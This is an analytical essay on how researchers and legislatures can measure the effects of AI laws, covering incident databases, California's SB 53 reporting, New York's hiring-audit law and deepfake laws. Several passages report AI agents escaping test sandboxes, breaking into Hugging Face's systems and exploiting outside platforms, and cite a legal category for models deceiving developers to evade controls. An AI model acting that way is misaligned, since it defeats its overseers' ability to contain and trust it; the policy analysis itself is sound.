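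Press databases also measure severity poorly. Abraham and colleagues used a severity rating from the database, and it put none of the 75 incidents in the "severe" category, even though people died in a Tesla in 2016 and in a collision with an Uber test car in 2018. The rating seems to measure regulatory or social impact rather than how badly people were hurt.

### What the mileage showed

An exposure denominator measures how much people use a system, and dividing a count of incidents by it gives a rate. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California from December 2020 to November 2024, the only period for which Abraham and colleagues had mileage. The press database has 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was almost flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years. Abraham and colleagues interpret this to mean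 that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the incident counts.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If the true rate had been constant, chance alone would have produced a slope at least that steep 27% of the time. The calculation also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. The incidents come from the database that the same paper found unreliable. Dividing the department's collision counts by its mileage figures would avoid both problems.

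The paper's treatment of self-driving cars shows why incident counts need a denominator, such as miles driven. Its rules put the cars in the "rapid expansion" phase, defined as incidents growing faster than use, in February 2025, the last month of data. But the mileage data had ended three months earlier, so the label was based on the raw incident count, and the researchers attribute the rise in that count to more cars on the road.

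For most AI products, the public has no measure of use comparable to mileage. As a proxy for deepfake use, Abraham and colleagues counted how many users had bookmarked each of eight open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of a bookmark every two years. Recorded deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but after adjusting for these bookmarks and for Google searches about deepfakes, the researchers found that the rise began in March 2022. Bookmarks are a poor measure of how many fakes people make, and a different proxy might have produced a different date. The same weakness is a reason for caution about the researchers' before-and-after test of deepfake policies.

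Even a company's own count of conversations can mislead, because conversations, unlike miles, vary in size. One might be a single question about the weather, and another might be an agent working unsupervised for a day. If agents replace short chats, harm per conversation could double while harm per hour of work falls. An evaluator should probably ask companies for several measures of use and check whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

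### Cause, place and definition

An incident can enter a record of AI harm only if somebody attributes it to AI. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but OpenAI didn't reveal until 21 July that the agents involved ran on its models (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

Harm is harder to attribute when a person acts on a chatbot's advice. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about chest pain, waits a week and has a heart attack. The hospital records the heart attack, but perhaps nobody asks about the chatbot. Even if somebody does, they can't know whether he would have waited anyway. An evaluator can avoid judging individual cases by comparing the total number of late-treated heart attacks in two states. But if chatbot advice contributes to 1 in 200 of them, a law that halves the chatbot-related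 cases will cut the total by only 0.25%, far too little for the comparison to detect.

Online harms are also hard to assign to a state. A fraudster abroad can use a company in California to clone the voice of someone in Ohio and take money from their mother in Texas. For a consumer law, it usually makes sense to count the harm where the victim lives, but police might record where the money went, and a company might know only where the account was opened. Recording harms in the wrong state makes laws look less effective. Suppose two states are the same size and a fifth of each state's harms are recorded in the other. A real gap of 25 harms will look like a gap of 15, because each misplaced case lowers one state's count and raises the other's.

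States may also count different things. If one state's agency publishes every complaint about chatbots and its neighbour publishes only those that investigators uphold, their totals aren't comparable. An evaluator can still compare percentage changes if the neighbour upholds the same share every year. But that comparison becomes misleading if a new law comes with extra investigators who uphold a larger share of complaints.

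The frontier laws seem to avoid this problem because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena find it uncertain whether the Hugging Face breach met each of these elements, especially the last. A California official told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. From 2027, officials in New York and Illinois will have to interpret the same definition, and may read it differently.

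The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the US still has no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring such reports. California's definition of a reportable AI incident may also change soon. Constantin reported that OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and in November the Governor of California announced a recommendation to expand incident reporting. Either change could sharply increase the number of reports even if models became safer.

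### Delay, secrecy and new models

In the self-driving data, press reports came 170 days after the incident on average. A delay that long can make a law look effective when it has no effect. Suppose a state has 10 incidents every month, before and after its law, and each takes six months to reach the database. At the end of the law's first year, the database will have all 120 incidents from the year before but only 60 from that first year, so the law will seem to have halved incidents.

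A comparison state with the same reporting delay would show the same false drop, so the two would cancel out. But if the law also requires companies to report within 15 days, the treated state will show about 115 incidents and the comparison state 60, and the law will seem to have added 55. An evaluator can wait until both records are nearly complete, or use past delays to estimate how many incidents are still missing. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting, and it works badly just after a law has changed the delays.

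Companies hold much of the missing data. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases contain only what somebody published or volunteered, while developers can keep comprehensive records on their own systems. Rishi Bommasani, part of a Stanford group that tracks AI companies' transparency, told CalMatters that the group had recently studied 13 companies and that only three regularly report incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have gone rogue at companies that kept quiet about it.

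Voluntary disclosures also cluster in time. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, though the incidents may not have happened in the same week. If a law had taken effect that August, there would have been a burst of disclosures in the year before it and probably fewer in the year after. Some incidents come out much later or only because outsiders find them. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes one from May 2026, involving the software library host RubyGems, that OpenAI did not report to European authorities.

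Outside investigators can examine only what the company allows. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the run-up to the Hugging Face breach, but only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and that the researchers agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Financial filings don't give a full count of AI harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies described to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Private companies such as OpenAI don't file there, yet OpenAI was linked to more of the incidents than any other company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. When a filing didn't mention the relevant risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company hadn't disclosed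 the cost.

Model updates that coincide with a law can also distort the comparison, unless they reach both states at once. Suppose most clinics in the treated state buy a chatbot from one vendor, and most clinics in the comparison state buy from another. If the first vendor releases a model with half the error rate a month after the law starts, the law will appear to have reduced errors. The evaluator could compare only clinics that use the same product, but incident records often don't list the product involved.

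### What SB 53's incident reports will contain

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to its findings, the legislature wanted authorities to be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An early warning needs less detail than a statistical series, so the provision shouldn't be judged as if it had been written for evaluators, although the reports will be their main official source.

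The office must give developers and the public a way to report incidents. The text of the section, in Counsel Stack, a legal research service, lists four items that the mechanism must include:

- **The date of the incident.** The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, but the date of discovery isn't on the list. An analyst therefore can't tell from these four items whether a company met the deadline. The European Commission distinguishes between the start, end and detection dates, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).
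- **The reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident.** This would let an analyst sort incidents into the four legal categories and see how each company reads the definition. A company that decides an incident doesn't qualify has no duty to send anything, so the office won't see its reasoning.
- **A "short and plain statement" describing it.** The text doesn't ask for the model's name, the place, the cause or the number of people affected.
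- **Whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.** This is a yes-or-no answer, so it is the easiest item to turn into a statistic.

Some of the omissions are reasonable. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that companies may find it hard to assess how many users were harmed when they first report, and that such questions may work better in a follow-up. SB 53 allows but doesn't require developers to amend a report. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a summary would probably leave open after an event like the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the developer took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. An evaluator would need the same answers to judge whether a company's precautions were improving.

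If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office has to review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

Exempting the reports from California's public records law may raise the reporting rate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, notes that some reporting systems in other sectors allow confidential reports to encourage people to come forward. But the exemption also prevents outsiders from estimating the reporting rate, because they can't match the state's incidents against a second list.

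Starting on 1 January 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an anonymised report each year. Each report will cover incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous one, so an incident from December 2026 might be counted in the report for 2026 or the one for 2027. The total could also rise with no change in the number of incidents if, for example, staff reviewed 5 public reports one year and 20 the next. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

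The section also lets developers comply with SB 53 by following a federal reporting rule that the office has designated. That rule must be at least as strict as California's, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. If a designation led several large developers to switch, the state's count could suddenly fall to almost nothing.

The section doesn't call for data on how much the models were used. If the yearly count doubled, the legislature couldn't tell from the reports whether use had grown or the models had become more dangerous.

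Outside researchers could learn roughly how many incidents the office reviewed and, if it publishes the breakdown, how many fell into each category and how many involved internal use. The office's own analysts could also measure the time between incident and report, but could not tell slow detection from slow filing. Neither group could estimate SB 53's effect, because the state had no such reports before 2026. The reports would be more useful as a baseline for evaluating a later change, such as compulsory testing, provided the definition of an incident stayed the same.

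Nobody seems to have published an incident total yet. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing of reports due to the legislature, showed none filed as of August 2026, and the first isn't due until 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

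The first report could well show zero, or close to it. That might mean that nothing serious happened, that companies didn't report what happened, or that the definition excluded it. The third explanation looks the most likely for 2026. The Governor of California's announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents of models escaping testing environments and exploiting weaknesses in outside platforms, and the state has said that the best known of these didn't qualify. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

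### Other sources of data

Evaluators of most AI laws will have to use records created for other purposes or collect new ones. Each source measures a different part of the chain from legal duty to harm, and a new law can distort each one differently.

| Source | What it measures well | Denominator | How a new AI law could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Financial losses that an insurer has checked | Policies in force | Insurers change what they cover |
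| Hospital and police records | Serious injuries and crimes | Population | Staff start asking about AI |
| Complaints | Which products cause trouble | Usually none | People learn that they can complain |
| Surveys | Harms that nobody reported | People asked | People learn to recognise AI |
| Test purchases | What a product does | Tests run | Companies recognise the testers |

Insurers have a reason to check whether a loss was real and what caused it, and they know how many customers they cover. But claims can take years to settle, and many people harmed by AI have no relevant policy. If an insurer starts excluding AI losses, its claims will fall even if harm is rising, so an evaluator should follow a group of policies whose terms didn't change.

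*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, had to build an index of incidents from other sources, and it lists their biases. Press coverage rises when the public gets interested in AI and falls as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, the resulting underreporting probably matters more than the overreporting. The number of misuse cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose depends on how much they invest in detection, and it includes harms they prevented. Notices to online platforms under EU law can count one incident several times when several users report it.

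Hospital and police records exist in every state, and a new AI law is less likely to affect them than to affect the reports it requires. These records usually don't show whether AI was involved, so they are most useful for categories in which AI is involved in a large share of cases, such as collisions with driverless cars. Adding a checkbox for AI to the forms would have the same effect as a new reporting duty, because the number of recorded AI cases would rise from the day the box appeared.

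Complaints are inexpensive to collect and can show which company or product to investigate. They are a poor measure of a disclosure law's effects, though, because the required notice tells people they are talking to a machine. Someone who would have complained about "your adviser" now complains about "your chatbot". An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by counting all complaints about the business, whether or not they mention AI.

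Surveys can reach people who never told anyone about a harm, and an evaluator can ask the same questions in every state. For rare harms, however, a few mistaken reports can outnumber the real ones. Suppose 0.5% of adults have lost money because of bad chatbot advice, and 1% of the others wrongly say that they have. The measured rate will be about 1.5%. If a law halves the real rate, the measured rate will fall by only a sixth, to about 1.25%, and the evaluator would need about 35,000 people in each survey to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Surveys are better for measuring common intermediate outcomes, such as whether people noticed a disclosure or asked for a human.

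Test purchases let the evaluator control two of the three terms in the formula. A researcher who puts the same 1,000 questions to chatbots in two states knows how much use there was and sees every dangerous answer, so the reporting rate is 100%. A difference between the states must come from the products or from chance. The questions have to resemble what real customers ask, and the researchers should vary their accounts and wording so that companies can't spot the tests. But a dangerous answer harms someone only if they act on it. A survey of real users could estimate what share of them do and whether it changed after the law.

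## What the first evaluations found

Researchers have published only a few attempts to estimate what American AI laws did, and nobody seems to have traced a law's effects from compliance to harm. Even compliance can be hard to measure, as researchers found with the most closely studied of these laws, a New York City law on hiring software.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish it, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex by dividing the rate at which the tool selects people in that group by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.84. Under a federal rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, a ratio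 below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

Five months after the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found published audits at 18 employers and notices about automated tools at 13.

Researchers can't calculate a compliance rate from either figure, because nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 391 had to comply. The rate for publishing audits would be 90% if 20 of them used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the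 law applies. An employer without a published audit may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding an embarrassing audit. So researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits have impact ratios above 0.8, but they probably make the typical tool look fairer than it is, because an employer with a bad ratio has good reason not to publish it. The city can fine a violator up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that uses the published ratio as evidence could cost far more.

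Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 audits from July 2023 to November 2024 and found that missing demographic data could hide ratios below 0.8. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men, 84 of 200 women, and 20 of 100 applicants whose sex the employer didn't record. An auditor who leaves out the last group gets a ratio of 0.84. If everyone in that group was a woman, the tool selected 104 of 300 women, or 35%, and the true ratio is 0.69.

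In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors placed test calls to the city's complaint system and reviewed companies' compliance, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Three quarters of the test calls went to the wrong place. City staff had found one problem at 32 companies, and the state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

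The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which will create a trap for evaluators. If city staff become as thorough as the state auditors, the official record will show a steep rise in violations even if employers comply no less than before. An evaluator could avoid this by having the newly trained staff review old audits as well. The misrouted calls may also help explain why Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the city when they published their study. (Applicants who never learn that an employer used a tool have nothing to complain about either.)

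Some employers responded to the law by giving up AI hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). At that point about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fair the recruiters who replaced the software were, and the law doesn't require audits of them. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination. To find out, somebody would have had to send matched fictitious applications to employers in New York and in another city, both before and after July 2023.

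### Campaign material under election-deepfake laws

Election-deepfake laws should be easier to evaluate, since about half the states have one and the laws took effect on different dates. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) uses material from the websites, X accounts and emails of candidates for federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025. About 45% of the 12,977 candidates had no usable material. The researchers ran the remaining candidates' text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and had an OpenAI model judge whether each image was AI-generated. They then scored each candidate from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (only AI content). The average score in 2024 was between 0.05 and 0.07 for every type of office.

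This outcome measures whether campaigns changed their behavior, which is an intermediate step in the causal chain, rather than whether they misled voters. The researchers estimated the laws' effect with a two-way fixed effects regression, in which 14 states adopted a law during the study period.

| Candidates | Estimated effect on the score | 95% interval | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
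| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 | 7,175 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 | 817 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 | 6,205 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 | 144 |

Both estimates are large next to the average score, although Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the one for all offices as essentially zero and the federal one as modest. The federal estimate of −0.035 means a fall of 0.035 in the score itself, not a fall of 3.5%, because the log-like transformation the researchers used barely changes numbers this small. A regression on the untransformed scores gives the same figure. That fall is more than half the average House candidate's 2024 score of 0.062. The estimate for all offices is nearly a third of the average. Its interval includes effects from removing almost all AI content to adding more than a third, so the data can't settle whether these laws work.

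The federal result is suspiciously strong, and it seems to rest on very little evidence. A fixed effects regression can estimate a law's effect only from states where some candidates ran without the law and others ran under it. By the paper's counts, every federal race was in the November 2024 general election except for nine special elections to the House. The three in 2023 were in Rhode Island, Utah and Virginia, and the six in 2025 were in Arizona, Florida, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia. According to the paper's list of laws, only Utah held federal races both before and after its law took effect.

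The federal estimate apparently depends on how the two candidates in one Utah special election compared with the state's candidates a year later. The researchers clustered their standard errors by state, a method Alvarez and colleagues found to be unreliable when only one unit is treated. The paper's robustness checks don't help much, because they reuse the same elections. The estimates for state offices have a milder version of the problem, because only four states held regular legislative elections in 2023 and two in 2025.

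The 2026 midterms will allow a better test. Kentucky, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Rhode Island and South Dakota enacted their laws in 2025, so their House candidates ran without a law in 2024 and will run under one in 2026. These states have only 16 House seats between them, but they also elect hundreds of state legislators. Six treated states are just enough for the test of whether every state's estimate has the same sign.

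#### Why a second model found more AI content

A second model in the same paper gives estimates in the opposite direction. Scores were 0.003 higher under disclosure laws and 0.009 higher under outright bans, or about 6% and 15% more AI content. Both differences are statistically significant.

The fixed effects regression uses only changes within a state, while the second model also uses differences between states. Suppose the average score in one state falls from 0.08 to 0.07 when its law starts, and a state without a law stays at 0.05. The change within the first state suggests that the law cut AI content by 0.01. Comparing the two states after the law starts suggests that it added 0.02. A model that mixes the two comparisons can therefore estimate either a decrease or an increase.

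Only Texas and Minnesota have bans, and neither state's status changed during the study. The figure for bans therefore shows only how campaigns in those two states differed from campaigns elsewhere. Perhaps legislators are more likely to act where campaigns already use a lot of AI. The fixed effects regression would be the better guide to the laws' effect if more states had held elections both before and after their laws.

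#### Deceptive content and all AI content

Neither model measures quite what the laws regulate. Of the 26 state laws in the study, at least 16 explicitly cover only deceptive content, such as a fake recording of an opponent. The researchers' score also counts harmless material, such as a policy page that a volunteer polished with a chatbot. The researchers left out video and audio, where a convincing fake might do the most damage. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, most of the laws apply only for 30 to 120 days before an election, but website text usually has no date, so the researchers counted all of it.

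Because of this mismatch, an evaluation could miss the effect of a very successful law. The average score is 0.06, so if 1% of the AI content in campaign material is deceptive, a law that eliminated all deceptive content would lower the score by 0.0006. The interval around the estimate for all offices extends 0.041 in each direction, nearly 70 times that amount.

Detector errors make small effects even harder to see. The researchers tested their image detector on 340 images from an earlier study, which had labelled half of them as AI-generated. The detector disagreed with the labels on almost 22% of the images, missing about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagging about a tenth of the others. At those error rates, about 10% of a campaign's images would be flagged even if none were AI-generated. The detector flagged only 6.1% of the campaigns' images, so it must wrongly flag a smaller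 share of campaign photographs than of test images, but nobody knows how much smaller.

Even if the detector made the same errors in every state, it would shrink a law's apparent effect. Cutting the true share of AI images by 10 percentage points would cut the flagged share by only about 6, because the detector would have missed a third of those images and would flag a tenth of the genuine ones that replaced them. A law could also lead campaigns to disguise their AI text so that detectors miss it, which would lower the score even if the campaigns used as much AI as before.

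The researchers also looked for the labels that disclosure laws require. They found none on the 505 images from X that the detector had flagged, and only one campaign website acknowledged that it contained AI content. But they didn't judge which of the images were deceptive, so they can't say how many needed a label, which is the same null compliance problem that arose in New York City.

Gueorguieva and colleagues offer their figures as a baseline for studying later elections and don't claim that any law changed candidates' behaviour. The scores could serve that purpose well if researchers keep using the same detectors on the same kinds of material. A new detector would change the scores even if campaigns didn't change, so researchers would need to run it on the old material too.

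### Twenty-two policies and one list of incidents

Abraham and colleagues, whose work on self-driving cars exposed the weaknesses of press reports, also used press reports to test 22 policies on deepfakes. The policies include election laws in Texas, California and Minnesota, rules on social media platforms, and international declarations. They measured risk with a monthly score based on the number of deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database, adjusted for press attention and the popularity of deepfake tools. For each policy, they compared the average score in the three months before it with the average in the three months after.

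| Policy | Date | Change in the risk score (standard deviations) | p-value after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas election-deepfake law | September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook contest to build deepfake detectors | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California deepfake laws | January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |

The researchers conclude that early platform rules reduced risk, but that laws and international frameworks can't reach the many anonymous people who make deepfakes. These comparisons are very weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. Until early 2022 the database gained only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, which averages less than one per three-month window. TikTok's apparent success may depend on whether a newspaper happened to cover one fake in the spring of 2020.

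Many of the windows also overlap. Facebook's contest, California's laws and a Facebook ban on deepfakes all began between 1 December 2019 and 6 January 2020, so their "after" periods cover mostly the same months. In the autumn of 2023, an American executive order, a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety came within three days of each other, so no method could separate their effects in monthly data.

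The effects of state laws are also hard to detect because the incidents come from all over the world. If 1 in 50 of them concerned an election in Texas, a Texas law that prevented every such incident would lower the total by only 2%.

Even with more incidents, the design could not separate a policy's effect from other changes at the time. When the researchers grouped the policies into four waves and used six-month windows, risk rose significantly after the first two. Abraham and colleagues suggest that risk was already rising, which is more plausible than early bans and technical standards making deepfakes more harmful. But an unrelated trend could equally explain the fall after TikTok's update. Comparing fakes on TikTok with fakes on a platform that left its rules unchanged could help somewhat to separate the update's effect from such a trend, though some people might move their fakes from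 one platform to the other.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and displacement

Researchers call it displacement when a rule moves harmful activity elsewhere instead of stopping it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for displacement after a change in federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, when the president had already said he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off.

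Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as a single shock and counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. One is the anonymous forum 4chan, and they call the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Because a federal law applies in every state, no state could serve as an untreated comparison. For each section with deepfakes, the researchers therefore built a synthetic control from the same site's sections for other kinds of pornography.

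| Section | Average weekly posts above or below the counterfactual | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The increase on Website A is large relative to its section's average of about 1,570 posts a week over the whole period. 4chan's request section averaged about 10,300 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 of its threads, 86% began with someone asking for a deepfake. Most of the people they wanted depicted seemed to be private individuals, such as classmates, colleagues and wives. These counts therefore measure the harm much more directly than the counts of audits in New York or of AI content in campaigns.

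The 4chan result is the least reliable. The researchers count a result as significant if it has the smallest possible p-value, but with only ten sections to rank, any given section would come first by chance a tenth of the time. The site had also been offline from 14 to 25 April and was still recovering when the House voted.

On Website A the rise began in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have been responding early to the bill, or to a British law that required many sites to assess their illegal content by 16 March. When they moved the start of the analysis to that date, the gap was nearly the same, at 763 posts a week. This shows that the increase was real, but it doesn't show that either law caused it.

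Better software could also have caused the gap. If AI image tools improved that spring, posts would have risen in the AI sections but not in the sections for ordinary photographs, so a synthetic control made from the ordinary sections would have fallen below the AI sections even without a new law. The Act also covers real images posted without consent, so it may have deterred some posts in the ordinary sections. That would make the counterfactual too low and the gap too large.

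The study also ended before one of the Act's main duties took effect, which was that platforms set up a process for removing images by May 2026. The researchers could therefore observe only the effect of the criminal penalties and the publicity. They found no sign that any of the three sites was removing deepfakes.

Measuring displacement requires counts from both the place that lost activity and the places that gained it. If a site that received 100 posts a week closes and other sites gain 60 a week, then 60% of the activity moved and the total fell by 40. Counting only the closed site would show a fall of 100, and counting only the other sites would show a rise of 60. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied only the surviving sites.

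The paper cites an earlier count of 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes. Over the seven years it gives for the site's lifetime, that is about 130 posts a week, though the site may have been much busier towards the end. Website A alone gained more than five times as many. If posts on the two sites are roughly comparable, people moving from MrDeepfakes can explain only a small part of the rise, and most of it was new activity.

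The results are decent evidence that the Act's passage and the closure didn't stop people from posting deepfakes on these sites. They are much weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the events caused the increase, and they don't show whether posting across the whole internet would have been higher without the Act.

Earlier crackdowns make displacement plausible, though. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe research on two anti-trafficking bills that Congress passed in 2018. Two large sex-advertising sites closed afterward. Within months, advertisements and visitors increased on offshore sites beyond the reach of American law, and violence against women apparently did not change. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after the discussion site Reddit banned a deepfake forum. Other bans reduced harmful activity on the platforms that imposed them, but an evaluator who studied only those platforms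 could mistake displacement for success.

State laws on sexual deepfakes are also hard to evaluate because posts on these sites don't show which state the poster or the victim lives in. Surveys that ask people whether anyone has made such an image of them could record the victim's state, but they would miss victims who don't know the image exists.

### Two older kinds of state law

State laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages are easier to study, because states adopted them at different times and Google publishes search data by state. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) used synthetic controls to compare states with and without these laws, following an analysis plan published in advance. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply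 had risen 48% and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, had risen 24%.

These percentages don't cancel out, because they apply to different numbers of searches. Suppose a state had 100 searches for the complying site and 40 for the other one. The first would fall by 51 and the second would rise by 19, so total searches would fall by 32. An evaluator who looked only at the complying site would overstate the fall by more than half. Some people would also have moved to smaller sites that nobody was tracking.

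If someone in a state with the law uses a VPN to appear to be in a state without it, their later searches may count towards the comparison state, making the law seem to have reduced searches by more than it did. Search data also can't show how many of the people who stopped searching were children, whom the laws were meant to protect.

Data breach laws are a closer parallel to AI disclosure laws. They require companies to tell people when someone may have gained access to their personal data, in the hope that customers will protect their accounts and that companies will improve their security to avoid sending such notices. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti applied a two-way fixed effects regression to complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity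 theft caused by data breaches by about 6%.

The estimate has weaknesses that AI evaluators will recognise. A breach notice may prompt people to look for signs of identity theft and then complain, which would make the laws seem less effective than they were. A national company may notify customers in every state once one state requires it, which shrinks the difference between states. Romanosky and colleagues also published years before Goodman-Bacon showed how states that already have a law can distort such a regression. RAND's simulations with opioid deaths showed that effects of this size are hard to detect even for common harms.

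Romanosky and colleagues nevertheless had much better data than anyone studying AI laws has today. The Commission collected the same kind of complaint in every state and had begun before most of the laws existed, and dozens of states adopted a law during the study period. An earlier version of their paper, which used fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect.

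## Writing the evaluation into the statute

The Federal Trade Commission collects comparable reports of identity theft from every state, but nobody does this for AI harm. A legislature that wants to know what its AI law did therefore has to write the collection of evidence into the law itself. Most of these arrangements are easy to make before the law takes effect, but some are impossible afterwards, because nobody can go back and measure conditions in the year before.

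Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, gives a reason to take the trouble. A legislature that can reverse a policy should often try one with uncertain results, even if it looks worse on average than the current rule. Suppose the current rule is worth 50 a year to the public. A new one has a 30% chance of being worth 120 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its average is 36. A legislature that tries the new rule for a year, learns which kind it is and keeps the better rule for the next nine can expect this much over the decade:

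36 + 9 × (0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 50) = 675

Never trying the new rule would give 500. But if nobody can tell after a year whether it worked, the legislature will probably go back to the old rule and end up with 36 + 9 × 50 = 486. In this example, being able to tell whether the new rule worked is worth 189, or nearly four years of the old rule's benefits.

The argument depends on being able to undo the policy cheaply. Listokin thinks the main obstacle is money already spent, rather than catastrophe or political inertia. Companies that have rebuilt their software to comply with a law can't recover the cost if the legislature repeals the law.

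### The outcome and the records

If a law promises only "safer AI", anyone can wait for the results and pick the figure that suits them. If the law had no effect and an evaluator tested 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The drafters can prevent this by naming one main outcome and the size of the effect they hope for.

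The size of the effect legislators hope for determines how large a study has to be. Stating it early may also show that no feasible study could detect the effect, while there is still time to choose a more common intermediate outcome. It also helps in interpreting a disappointing result. Suppose legislators thought a duty was worth its cost only if it cut harm by 20%, and the study estimates a cut of between 0 and 8%. The duty has then failed their test, even though it may do a little good. Naming the outcome costs no money, but it may lose the bill some support. Some legislators back disclosure duties because they think people have a right to know when they are talking to a machine, and no figure on harm would change their minds.

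The next choice is when to start collecting data. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires companies that use automated tools for important decisions to keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance for at least three years. The duty covers only decisions made from 1 January 2027, so it creates no baseline from before that date. The parts of the act that tell the attorney general to write rules took effect on passage. The legislature could have added a duty, also effective on passage, to preserve the decision logs that companies already had. Those logs would make a better baseline than data from a reporting duty announced a year ahead, because companies could improve their decisions before reporting began.

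Three years is also a short time to keep records. An evaluator who starts work in February 2030 may find that companies have deleted their records from January 2027. By then the attorney general's yearly enforcement figures will have stopped too. They begin in January 2028, and the subsection that requires them expires on 1 January 2030, so the legislature will probably get two sets. The subsection apparently expires because it also gives companies a temporary right to fix violations before facing a lawsuit.

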